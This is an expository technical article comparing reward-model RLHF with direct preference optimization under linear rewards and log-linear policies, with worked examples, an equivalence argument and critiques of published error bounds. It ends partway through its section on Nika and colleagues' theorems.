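# Reward-model RLHF and direct preference optimization compared: error bounds under log-linear policies

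## What are the two methods, and how can their errors be compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another system that chooses among actions, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Usually, engineers first fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, to these judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, fits the language model directly to the judgements, without a reward model. Because both methods use the same data and aim at the same objective, we can ask which comes closer to the best achievable model given the same number of judgements, and by how much. Most of the theory on this question makes the simplifying assumptions that rewards are linear in known features and that the model's probabilities are "log-linear" in features.

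The modern two-stage method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. The method was later applied to language models, where RLHF is now one component of a longer "post-training" process, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. That same year, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) introduced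 the linear theory of reward estimation for RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

### Prompts, responses and noisy comparisons

A prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution over prompts, and a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, such as a language model, gives the probability of each possible response $y$. The dataset holds $n$ labelled comparisons $(x_i, y_i^w, y_i^l)$, where an annotator saw two responses to $x_i$ and preferred $y_i^w$ (the winner) to $y_i^l$ (the loser). The two responses often come from the model before preference training.

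Theory needs a model of how annotators choose, and nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

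Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. The formula also follows if the annotator perceives each reward plus an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger sum, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains.

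It is still an assumption, and people don't always fit it. Christiano and colleagues had to add a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random, because human error does not vanish when one clip is obviously better. The basic model also gives all annotators one reward, but annotators differ from one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

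DPO uses the fact that comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no choice probability. More generally, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same choice probabilities, so no method can tell them apart from comparison data.

### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

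The first paper to compare the two methods' bounds directly was by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, and its definitions serve as the standard ones. A linear reward has the form

$$r_\omega(x,y) = \omega^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad \omega \in \mathbb{R}^{d_R}, \quad \|\omega\|_2 \le F,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d_R$ numbers describing the prompt and response. A log-linear policy has the form

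$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y')\big)}, \qquad \theta \in \mathbb{R}^{d_P}, \quad \|\theta\|_2 \le B,$$

with its own features $\psi$ and its own dimension $d_P$. Both feature vectors have length at most 1. Nika and colleagues also keep rewards between 0 and 1, which under Bradley–Terry caps every preference at 73 percent. A comparison on which 95 of 100 annotators agree therefore falls outside their setting unless one rescales.

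The linearity assumption is closer to practice than it sounds, at least for rewards. A typical reward model is a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a single scoring layer, which is linear in the network's internal representation. According to Liu and colleagues, that representation has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The theory leaves out the training of the representation itself. Zhu and colleagues note that in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, the representation was adjusted during reward training, while their analysis freezes it and fits only the last layer.

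The norm bounds $F$ and $B$ affect the constants in the error bounds. A comparison is most informative when the two responses are close in reward, and almost uninformative when one wins nearly every time, because a hundred unanimous labels fit a reward difference of 6 about as well as one of 10. In the estimation guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, this effect appears as a factor $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{-m} + e^{m})$, where $m$ is the product of the bounds on feature length and parameter length. The guaranteed error grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$, and $\gamma$ falls from about 0.20 at $m = 1$ to below 0.007 at $m = 5$. No guarantee is possible if the true scores can be arbitrarily large, which *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved for the basic problem of scoring a fixed set of items.

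### The two-stage method

The first stage is maximum likelihood. Among the allowed rewards, it selects the one under which the observed choices were most probable, by minimizing

$$L_R(\omega) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\Big(\omega^\top\big[\phi(x_i,y_i^w) - \phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big]\Big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Write $\hat r$ for the fitted reward.

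The second stage looks for a policy with high fitted reward that stays near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, \hat r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The temperature $\beta > 0$ weights this penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and a policy that drifts too far can produce bad responses that score well.

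This maximization has an exact solution. Take one prompt and any reward $r$, and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solve the definition for $r(x,y)$, substitute it into the objective, and the objective for that prompt becomes

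$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$. The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by the temperature. If the reward is linear and the reference policy is log-linear, the logarithm of $\pi_r$ is also linear in the features, apart from the normalizer. This is why the theory pairs linear rewards with log-linear policies.

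Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Engineers therefore approximate the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. Most of the bounds don't account for this difficulty. Nika and colleagues first assume an oracle that solves each optimization problem exactly, which isolates the statistical error that comes from having only $n$ labels.

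### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues ran the closed form backwards. If $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $\beta \log Z(x)$, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt it appears in both rewards, and subtraction removes it:

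$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Bradley–Terry needs nothing except this difference. One can therefore write the likelihood of the annotators' choices in terms of the policy alone, and fit the policy by minimizing

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

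The quantity $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the policy's implicit reward. Training by gradient descent raises the probability of each winner and lowers that of each loser, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. This training needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy.

For log-linear policies the DPO loss is also a logistic regression. The policy's own normalizer cancels in the same way, and the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes

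$$\beta\left(\theta^\top\big[\psi(x,y^w)-\psi(x,y^l)\big] - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right).$$

(Nika and colleagues print the reference term without its factor $\beta$. Their general formula has it, so this looks like a slip.)

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a single prompt has two possible responses, a reference policy picks each with probability 0.5, and 70 of 100 annotators prefer the first. Let $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for their summarization experiments.

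In the first stage of the two-stage method, the likelihood is highest when the predicted preference equals the observed share, $\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2) = 0.7$. Hence

$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_2 = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.$$

In the second stage the uniform reference cancels from the closed form, and the optimal policy picks the first response with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.847/0.5}}{e^{0.847/0.5}+1} = \frac{5.44}{6.44} = 0.845.$$

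DPO arrives at the same number in one step. Its loss is lowest when $\sigma\big(0.5\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\big) = 0.7$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for the first response, and the solution is again 0.845. (The exact conditions for such agreement come in the next section.)

The policy would pick the first response 70 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, matching the annotators, but 99.98 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper.

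With a hundred labels, the estimated reward difference is also quite uncertain. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} = 0.22$, so an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.42 to 1.27. Dividing by $\beta = 0.5$ gives policies that pick the first response between 70 and 93 percent of the time. Error bounds describe how this uncertainty shrinks as $n$ grows, when there are thousands of features instead of one number.

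### Two ways to measure the shortfall

The error of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ can be measured with or without the KL penalty. Let $J(\pi)$ be the objective of both methods, expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. The regularized gap is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, which equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$ when $\pi^*$ is the unrestricted optimum, as derived above. The unregularized gap is the highest achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of $\hat\pi$, with no penalty in either term.

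These measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose the true preference for the first response in the example is 65 percent, and the 70 out of 100 was slightly high by chance. The true reward difference is then 0.619, and the policy with the best regularized value picks the first response with probability 0.775.

| Policy | Probability of first response | Regularized gap | Unregularized gap |
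|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.310 |
| Regularized optimum | 0.775 | 0 | 0.139 |
| Learned from 100 labels | 0.845 | 0.008 | 0.096 |
| Always the first response | 1.000 | 0.127 | 0 |

The learned policy reflects an overestimate of the reward difference, so it earns more unregularized reward than the regularized optimum. With unlimited labels, both methods would converge to the second row of the table, where the regularized gap is zero but the unregularized gap is still 0.139. More comparisons can't remove this remaining gap because it comes from $\beta$. Reducing it requires a smaller $\beta$, which magnifies the effect of any error in the estimated reward difference on the policy's log-odds.

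Papers differ in which measure they report. Nika and colleagues state their main results for the unregularized gap and keep the difference between the two gaps as a separate term. Zhu and colleagues also use plain reward, for a greedy policy that always takes the response with the highest estimated reward, with no KL penalty. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, analyse DPO by the regularized gap. Bounds from different papers may therefore concern different quantities, and the choice of gap will matter for nearly every comparison of rates.

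### Upper bounds, lower bounds and minimax rates

An upper bound guarantees that, on every problem satisfying the assumptions, a particular method's error with $n$ comparisons is at most a stated amount, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A lower bound, in the usual sense, means that for any method, some problem in the class makes its error at least a stated amount. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate is how this error scales with quantities such as sample size and dimension. When a method's upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, the minimax rate is known, and no other method can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

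Shah and colleagues consider $d$ items with unknown scores and $n$ noisy comparisons between pairs of them. They measure error in a norm that weights score differences by how often each pair is compared. Maximum likelihood has squared error of order at most $d/n$, and no estimator has a worst-case squared error of smaller order. Twice as many items therefore require about twice as many comparisons for the same error. The error itself shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a rate is easy to misread if it is quoted without its error measure.

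The constants omitted from a bound stated "up to constants" can be large. Here they grow exponentially with the maximum allowed size of the scores, as described above. A smaller upper bound for method A than for method B also does not establish that A is better, because the difference may come from a tighter proof. Showing that B is worse requires a lower bound for B, based on a problem where B provably does badly while A does well.

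### Coverage

The error depends on which responses people compared, as well as on the number of comparisons. Suppose the example included a third response that no annotator saw and that shares no features with the other two. Any reward for it would fit the data equally well, so the data could not determine how good a policy is if it puts weight on that response. Another million labels on the first two responses would not help. Coverage is the extent to which the data bear on the responses that a policy might produce.

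With features, coverage becomes a property of directions. Zhu and colleagues collect the feature differences in a matrix,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big]\big[\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big]^\top,$$

which is large in the directions along which the compared responses often differed and small or zero elsewhere. Their bound on the reward estimate holds in the norm that $\Sigma$ defines. Roughly, the estimate is good at predicting further comparisons like those in the data. To turn this into a statement about a policy, one multiplies by a factor for how well the data cover what that policy does.

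Some gaps in the information from comparisons are harmless. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, but that weight isn't needed to rank them because the feature has the same value in both.

Papers compute the coverage factor in different ways. Nika and colleagues use the worst direction, $\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\|_2$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse finite. This requires global coverage, meaning that the data must be informative about everything that any policy in the class might produce. Zhu and colleagues give a guarantee for a modified learner that penalizes poorly covered responses. It uses only the average features of one good policy, so it requires only single-policy coverage, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the two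 responses differ by one unit in the first feature only in 99 percent of comparisons, and by one unit in the second only in the other 1 percent. The worst-direction factor is then about 10. For a good policy whose average features lie entirely along the first coordinate, the single-policy factor is about 1.

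## When do the two methods give exactly the same policy?

In the example with one prompt and two responses, both methods picked the first response with probability 0.845. More generally, when the reward and the policy are linear in the same features, the two-stage method and DPO return the same policy on every dataset, as long as neither method adds a penalty or cap and both are optimized exactly.

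### The change of variables

Let the reward and the policy share one feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ with $d$ entries, let the reference policy be log-linear with parameter $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and put no limit on the length of either parameter vector. Both policies' normalizers cancel, and the expression inside DPO's logistic function becomes

$$\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\big[\phi(x,y^w)-\phi(x,y^l)\big].$$

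Now substitute $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. The result is $\omega^\top[\phi(x,y^w)-\phi(x,y^l)]$, which is the expression inside the reward-model loss. Therefore

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = L_R\big(\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big) \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

Substituting $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss. Each $\theta$ corresponds to exactly one $\omega$, so if $\hat\omega$ minimizes the reward-model loss, then $\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \hat\omega/\beta$ minimizes the DPO loss.

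The second stage then turns $\hat\omega$ into a policy. By the closed form, the exact optimum for the fitted reward is

$$\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat\omega^\top\phi(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\big(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\hat\omega/\beta\big)^\top\phi(x,y)\Big),$$

which is the log-linear policy with parameter $\hat\theta$, the DPO policy.

The argument doesn't require the true reward to be linear, the annotators to follow Bradley–Terry, or the data to have any particular coverage. If the model is wrong, both methods still give the same policy. Their regularized gaps are therefore equal, as are their unregularized gaps, so an upper bound on either gap for one method also holds for the other.

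In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different set-up. They write the reward as $\beta\theta^\top\psi(y)$ and the policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\theta^\top\psi(y))$ up to normalization, so the reference policy can have any form and both methods estimate the same $\theta$. They remark that in this "linear bandit" model, where a whole response counts as a single action, there is "no difference in sample complexity", meaning the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. They attribute this to both methods having the same optimal parameter. A shared optimum doesn't by itself imply equal sample complexity, because two estimators can approach the same target at different speeds. But the two losses are also identical here, which makes the estimates equal at every $n$. To find a difference between the methods, Shi and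 colleagues had to move to policies that are linear token by token.

### Matching classes in general

Linearity is not essential. What matters is that the rewards available to the two-stage method match the implicit rewards available to DPO. Write $\mathcal F$ for the reward class and

$$\mathcal F_\Pi = \Big\{\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} : \pi\in\Pi\Big\}$$

for the implicit rewards of the policy class $\Pi$. Suppose that $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal F_\Pi$ contain the same functions once we treat two rewards as equal whenever they differ only by a function of the prompt. Matched rewards then assign the same probability to every label, so the best-fitting reward in $\mathcal F$ is the implicit reward of the DPO policy, up to a prompt-only shift. The closed form turns that reward back into the policy it came from. Since this policy already belongs to $\Pi$, restricting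 the second stage to $\Pi$ changes nothing.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) were the first to prove a result of this kind for matching classes, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their basic theorem omits the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. The rewards are log-probabilities of policies. Under exact optimization, fitting the policy by maximum likelihood gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it. They summarize this as the invariance of maximum likelihood to reparameterization.

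The paper's second theorem restores the reference policy but adds an assumption that the policy that fits the data best among all policies belongs to $\Pi$. The theorem needs this assumption because the paper matches rewards to $\log\pi$ rather than $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can give a function outside the class. The assumption is strong on a finite dataset. If a response won its only comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its odds against the loser grow, so no best-fitting policy exists. Log-linear policies don't need the assumption when the reference is also log-linear, because the difference of two linear functions is linear.

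Proposition 6 of Shi and colleagues compares $\mathcal F$ with $\mathcal F_\Pi$ directly, so the matching condition includes the reference policy. They prove that the two methods reach the same regularized value when the classes match, even if the true reward and the optimal policy lie outside them. They state the result for unlimited data, but the argument above works for any dataset with a unique best fit.

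Swamy and colleagues also describe the two methods geometrically. The two-stage method first projects the data to the closest reward in $\mathcal F$, then projects that reward's ideal policy to the closest policy in $\Pi$, using a different version of the KL divergence at each step. DPO projects the data to $\Pi$ in one step. When the classes match, the second projection changes nothing because the ideal policy is already in $\Pi$. Passing data through a reward model cannot add information, and here it loses none because one can recover the policy from the reward.

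For real language models, the two methods' policies match only approximately, because the reward model gives the finished text a single score, while the policy multiplies the probabilities of individual tokens. Swamy and colleagues later ran experiments on why the two-stage method still tends to perform better in practice.

### What breaks the equality

Even when the classes differ, DPO's policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, as Shi and colleagues point out. The two-stage policy is likewise optimal for the fitted reward. With shared features, the policies can therefore differ only if the methods fit different rewards or the second stage does not reach its optimum, both of which happen easily.

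The simplest case is a ridge penalty, which discourages long parameter vectors. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$ to the reward-model loss corresponds to adding $\frac{\lambda\beta^2}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to the DPO loss. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the DPO loss instead, with the same $\lambda$, multiplies the penalty's strength by $1/\beta^2$ and pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution rather than the reference.

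The effect is large at ordinary temperatures. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators preferred the first response and the reference policy was uniform. If the responses have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and $\lambda = 0.1$, then the penalized reward solves $\sigma(\omega) + 0.1\,\omega = 0.7$, which gives $\hat\omega = 0.583$ instead of the unpenalized 0.847. For DPO, the implicit reward difference $u = \beta\theta$ solves $\sigma(u) + (0.1/\beta^2)\,u = 0.7$, which gives $u = 0.309$ at $\beta = 0.5$ and only $u = 0.020$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

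| Probability of the first response | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Either method, no penalty | 0.845 | 0.9998 |
| Two-stage, ridge penalty on $\omega$ | 0.762 | 0.997 |
| DPO, ridge penalty on $\theta$ | 0.650 | 0.549 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, with the same data and the same nominal penalty, the two-stage method produces a policy that nearly always picks the first response, while DPO's policy picks it about half the time. Multiplying DPO's penalty by $\beta^2$ would remove the whole difference, so the difference is not evidence that the two-stage method uses the data better.

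Hard limits on parameter norms, such as the bounds $F$ on $\|\omega\|$ and $B$ on $\|\theta\|$ in Nika and colleagues, have the same problem. In reward coordinates, the limit on $\theta$ gives a ball of radius $\beta B$ around $-\beta\theta_{\text{ref}}$, while the limit on $\omega$ gives a ball of radius $F$ around zero. They coincide only if $\theta_{\text{ref}} = 0$ and $F = \beta B$. The parameter of the second-stage optimum can have norm as large as $\|\theta_{\text{ref}}\| + F/\beta$. With $F = 1$, a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, $B$ must be at least 10 to guarantee that the policy class contains this optimum.

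Keeping rewards between 0 and 1, as Nika and colleagues do, also makes the two methods give different policies. If 95 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, the unrestricted estimate of the reward difference is $\ln 19 = 2.94$, but the cap reduces it to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ with a uniform reference, the two-stage policy then picks the first response 88 percent of the time, while DPO without a corresponding cap picks it 99.7 percent of the time.

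The equality can also fail when no comparison involves some direction $v$ in feature space, so that $v^\top[\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)] = 0$ for all $i$. Adding any multiple of $v$ to $\hat\omega$ then leaves the loss unchanged, so each method has a line of equally good fits. The two lines still correspond under the change of variables, but the point each method reaches depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent never moves along $v$, so the component along $v$ stays at its starting value. DPO normally starts at the reference policy and therefore keeps that policy's component. A reward model with a randomly initialized scoring layer keeps a random one. If this random component gives an uncompared response an extra reward of 0.5, the second stage at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the response's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Starting the scoring layer at zero avoids this.

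The learning rate matters as well as the starting point. A DPO gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\theta$ changes the implicit reward by $\eta\beta^2$ times the gradient of the reward-model loss. At $\beta = 0.1$ and equal learning rates, DPO's implicit reward therefore changes a hundred times more slowly than the reward model, and stopping both methods after the same number of steps gives different policies. Scaling DPO's learning rate by $1/\beta^2$ makes the two paths identical. The convergence theorem for DPO in Nika and colleagues uses a learning rate of that order.

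Finally, the second stage may stop short of its optimum, as PPO generally does. By the closed form, if the policy $\pi$ falls short of the best penalized fitted reward by $\varepsilon$, then the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}})$ over prompts is exactly $\varepsilon/\beta$. For example, a shortfall of 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a divergence of 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any given set of responses then differ by at most 22 percentage points on average. When the temperature $\beta$ is small, a policy can therefore be nearly optimal in penalized reward and still differ considerably from the DPO policy.

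### When the reward and the policy have different features

Suppose now that the reward uses features $\phi$ and the policy uses features $\psi$. Even if the true reward is linear in $\phi$, the optimal policy need not be log-linear in $\psi$, and then DPO has no chance of finding it. Lemma 4.1 of Nika and colleagues gives a condition that rules this out. By the closed form, the optimal policy's log-probabilities are $\theta_{\text{ref}}^\top\psi + \omega^{*\top}\phi/\beta$, minus the normalizer. For the policy to be log-linear in $\psi$, it is enough to find a $\theta^*$ with

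$$(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\psi(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\omega^{*\top}\phi(x,y)\quad\text{for all } (x,y).$$

This is possible for every $\omega^*$ if each reward feature is a fixed linear combination of policy features, that is, if $\phi(x,y) = M\psi(x,y)$ for some matrix $M$. Then $\theta^* = \theta_{\text{ref}} + M^\top\omega^*/\beta$.

Nika and colleagues state the condition in terms of the column spaces of two feature matrices, but it should use the row spaces. Their matrices have one column for each prompt–response pair, so the columns of the two matrices have different lengths whenever $d_R \ne d_P$. Their proof also omits the factor $1/\beta$. This does not affect whether a solution exists, but with the factor restored, $\theta^*-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ grows as $\beta$ shrinks and may exceed the norm bound $B$. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. A reward feature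 that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, has no effect on the optimal policy, so the policy features don't have to reproduce it.

The lemma guarantees that both methods can represent the right target policy. They can still give different policies on finite data, because DPO may also use combinations of policy features that no reward in the class can match.

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with a single reward feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. The policy has a separate parameter for each response, so the span condition holds. Out of 100 annotators, 70 prefer B to A, and out of another 100, 60 prefer C to B. The linear reward must have the same difference between B and A as between C and B, so it fits the pooled share of 65 percent. DPO fits 70 and 60 percent separately. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference, the two-stage policy picks C with probability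 0.73 and DPO picks it with probability 0.66. If the true share is 65 percent in both comparisons, the methods converge to the same policy as labels accumulate, but DPO has an extra parameter that can fit noise (see the section on unequal dimensions). For the two fits to coincide on every dataset, the reward and policy features must have the same span, up to functions of the prompt alone.

### Does the reference policy have to agree with the annotators?

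Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence rests on a hidden condition. In every labelled pair, they require the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. By the closed form, this is the same as

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y^w)-r^*(x,y^l)}{\beta}.$$

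Their Theorem 3.5 states that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds for every pair in the data. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the response that people like less.

The change of variables doesn't require this condition, so the "only if" part can't be right for log-linear policies. In the two-response example, 70 percent of annotators prefer the first response and $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the reference policy now picks that response only 10 percent of the time. The first response's log-odds under the reference policy are $-2.20$, and the reward adds $0.847/0.5 = 1.69$, so the total stays below zero and the condition fails. The two-stage optimum picks the first response with probability $p = 0.377$. DPO's loss is lowest when $\sigma\big(0.5\,[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+2.20]\big) = 0.7$, which also gives $p = 0.377$.

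Yang and colleagues' proof is mistaken because it counts only the labels in which $y^w$ won. They start from the optimal policy, shift some probability from the loser to the winner, and find that the DPO loss falls. But under Bradley–Terry, some annotators choose the other response, and the same shift raises the loss on their labels. When the loss includes both kinds of label, the two effects cancel exactly at the optimal policy, whatever the reference policy. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so if it were valid, it would show that DPO misses the optimum even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution behind DPO is correct whichever response the optimal policy prefers.

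On finite data, DPO can move away from the policy that is optimal for the true reward, but the reference policy doesn't cause this. It happens when the labels are separable, meaning that some linear score ranks the winner above the loser in every comparison. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the parameters grow without limit, so it has no finite optimum. The reward-model loss is the same function, so it has no finite optimum on the same data either. Separable labels are likely when there are few comparisons per feature and become rare as the number of noisy comparisons grows. The condition of Yang and colleagues is therefore not needed for the two methods to give the same policy, either at the population level or on finite data.

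Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO can get stuck at policies that still prefer the worse response, because its gradients shrink as the policy improves on the reference. For log-linear policies the loss is convex, so gradient descent with a suitable step size can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Gradients shrink in the same way in ordinary logistic regression, and when a reward model is trained on the same pairs.

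The paper is right that the shared target can be unattractive. In the example, the target of both methods is a policy that picks the majority's favourite only 38 percent of the time, which is a poor result. The KL penalty causes this, and any $\beta$ below 0.39 would make the policy favour the first response. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5 percent of preference pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, at $\beta = 0.1$. But the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, and longer texts usually have much lower total probability, so a pair can violate the condition simply because the longer answer won. The reward scores were also probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The average reward term $\Delta r^*/\beta$ was only 0.20, which means a reward difference of 0.02, and on that scale this would correspond to a 50.5 percent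 preference.

In a further experiment, they trained reference models on rejected responses and then compared DPO with their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss. When they used 20 percent of the data to spoil the reference, their method won 27.6 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 17.2 percent for DPO. The margin may well be useful when the reference policy is bad. But the experiment didn't include a two-stage method, so it can't show whether DPO and two-stage RLHF diverge.

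## What did the first direct comparison of error bounds prove?

Nika and colleagues presented the first direct comparison at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their main result, leaving out coverage and the effect of the KL penalty, is that the two-stage method has an error of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO has an error of order $d_P/(\beta n)$. With a hundred times as many preference comparisons, the first error falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. But with shared features both methods return the same policy, so their errors must be equal (the next section explains this conflict). The paper's proofs also contain several slips, one of which changes how DPO's bound depends on coverage.

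### The two theorems

Nika and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry annotators, a linear true reward and an oracle for exact optimization. They also assume that the reference policy and the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective are both log-linear. Shi and colleagues later split the performance gap into a part that comes from what the model classes can represent and a part that comes from finite samples. Under Nika and colleagues' assumptions, only the finite-sample part remains.

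Write $G(\pi)$ for the unregularized gap of a policy and $D(\pi)$ for the difference between its unregularized and regularized gaps. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two-stage policy satisfies

$$G(\hat\pi)-D(\hat\pi)\asymp\Lambda_R\,\varepsilon_R,\qquad\text{where}\quad \varepsilon_R^2=\lambda F^2+\frac{d_R+\log(6/\delta)}{n\,S_R^2}.$$

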